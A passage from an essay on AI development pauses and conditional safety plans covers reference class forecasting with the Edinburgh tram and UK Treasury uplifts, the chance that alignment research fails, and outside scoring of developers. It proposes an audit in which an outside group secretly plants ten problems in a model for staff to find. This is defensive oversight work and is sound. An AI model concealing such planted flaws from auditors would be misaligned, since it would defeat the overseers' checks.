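A pause can also delay capabilities by less than its full length if companies spend it buying chips and saving up ideas. If they make two years of progress in the first year after a two-year pause, the pause has delayed capabilities by only one year.

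### Choosing a realistic date

Even a conditional plan needs a realistic date, because someone has to decide how much money to set aside and how long the wait might last. Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. Its best-known version comes from British transport planning, where it has three steps:

1. Collect similar finished projects. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI assembled 46 rail projects for Britain's Department for Transport.
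2. Put their overruns in order. Half of the rail projects had overrun by 40 percent or less, and four fifths by 57 percent or less.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun to accept, and raise the new estimate by the matching amount.

Engineers used these figures that year to review a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its base cost was £255 million, and its promoters had allowed £320 million, including a contingency. The procedure gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget (255 × 1.40) and £400 million for an 80 percent chance (255 × 1.57). Edinburgh opened a tram line in 2014, about three years late, at a cost of £776 million. The route and design had changed, so the comparison is inexact, but the corrected estimates were closer to the final cost than the promoters' figure and apparently still much too low.

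The UK Treasury asks government planners to make a simpler correction for optimism bias. It bases its percentages on the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of 50 large public projects. The table gives the maximum increases, or uplifts.

| Type of project | Added to construction time | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 24% |
| Unusual buildings | 39% | 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 44% |
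| Unusual civil engineering | 25% | 66% |
| Equipment and development | 54% | 200% |

The last category is closest to research, and its delay factor of 1.54 is almost the same as the average for American weapons in the 1950s. Planners normally start from the maximum correction and reduce it as they show they have dealt with particular causes of overruns. This rewards good management, but it also lets optimistic planners argue the correction away.

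The evidence that such corrections help is encouraging but limited. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with standard techniques on real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. Researchers have not tested it on programs with unsolved scientific goals. A drop in overruns after a government introduces uplifts would be weaker evidence, because any large enough budget increase reduces overruns, even if the new estimates don't better predict which projects will be expensive. Managers may also spend the extra money because they have it.

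The procedure also assumes that every project finishes, which is a more basic problem for research programs. Since 40 percent of the curriculum teams that Fox remembered never finished, no date would have given a ministry an 80 percent chance of getting its textbook. If alignment research also has about a 40 percent chance of never succeeding, no extension of the deadline can give a plan that depends on it an 80 percent chance of working. The plan therefore has to include what to do if the research fails.

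### Keeping score

Someone other than the developer should judge whether the test in a conditional plan has been passed. Amodei concedes that in Anthropic's long risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has begun working with embedded outside evaluators. They will need both access to their evidence and the right to publish it, which METR only partly had at Anthropic.

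The judges also need a fixed goal. Anthropic could make its interpretability target for 2027 easier to score by committing to a specific test. An outside group would secretly plant ten problems in Anthropic's most capable model, and the company's staff would have until December 31, 2027, to find at least nine with no more than one false alarm. Passing wouldn't prove the model safe, but everyone could agree on whether the company had passed. If researchers later find a better test, they can add it and still report the result of the first.

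Finally, developers should record how their staff's expectations change by asking the same people the same question repeatedly, as Souder did at Monsanto. The answers should be private, so that nobody has to sound confident in front of a manager.

The estimated chance of meeting a deadline should usually fall as time passes without success. Suppose a researcher gives a project an 80 percent chance of success within four years, spread evenly at 20 percentage points a year. If two years pass without success, the remaining possibilities are 40 points of success and 20 points of failure, so the chance of meeting the deadline is 40/60, or 67 percent. After three years it is 20/40, or 50 percent, and with six months left it is 33 percent. Good intermediate results could justify a higher figure, but a researcher who still says 80 percent after three years should be able to name them. A company could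 agree in advance to postpone training if the typical estimate falls below 50 percent.
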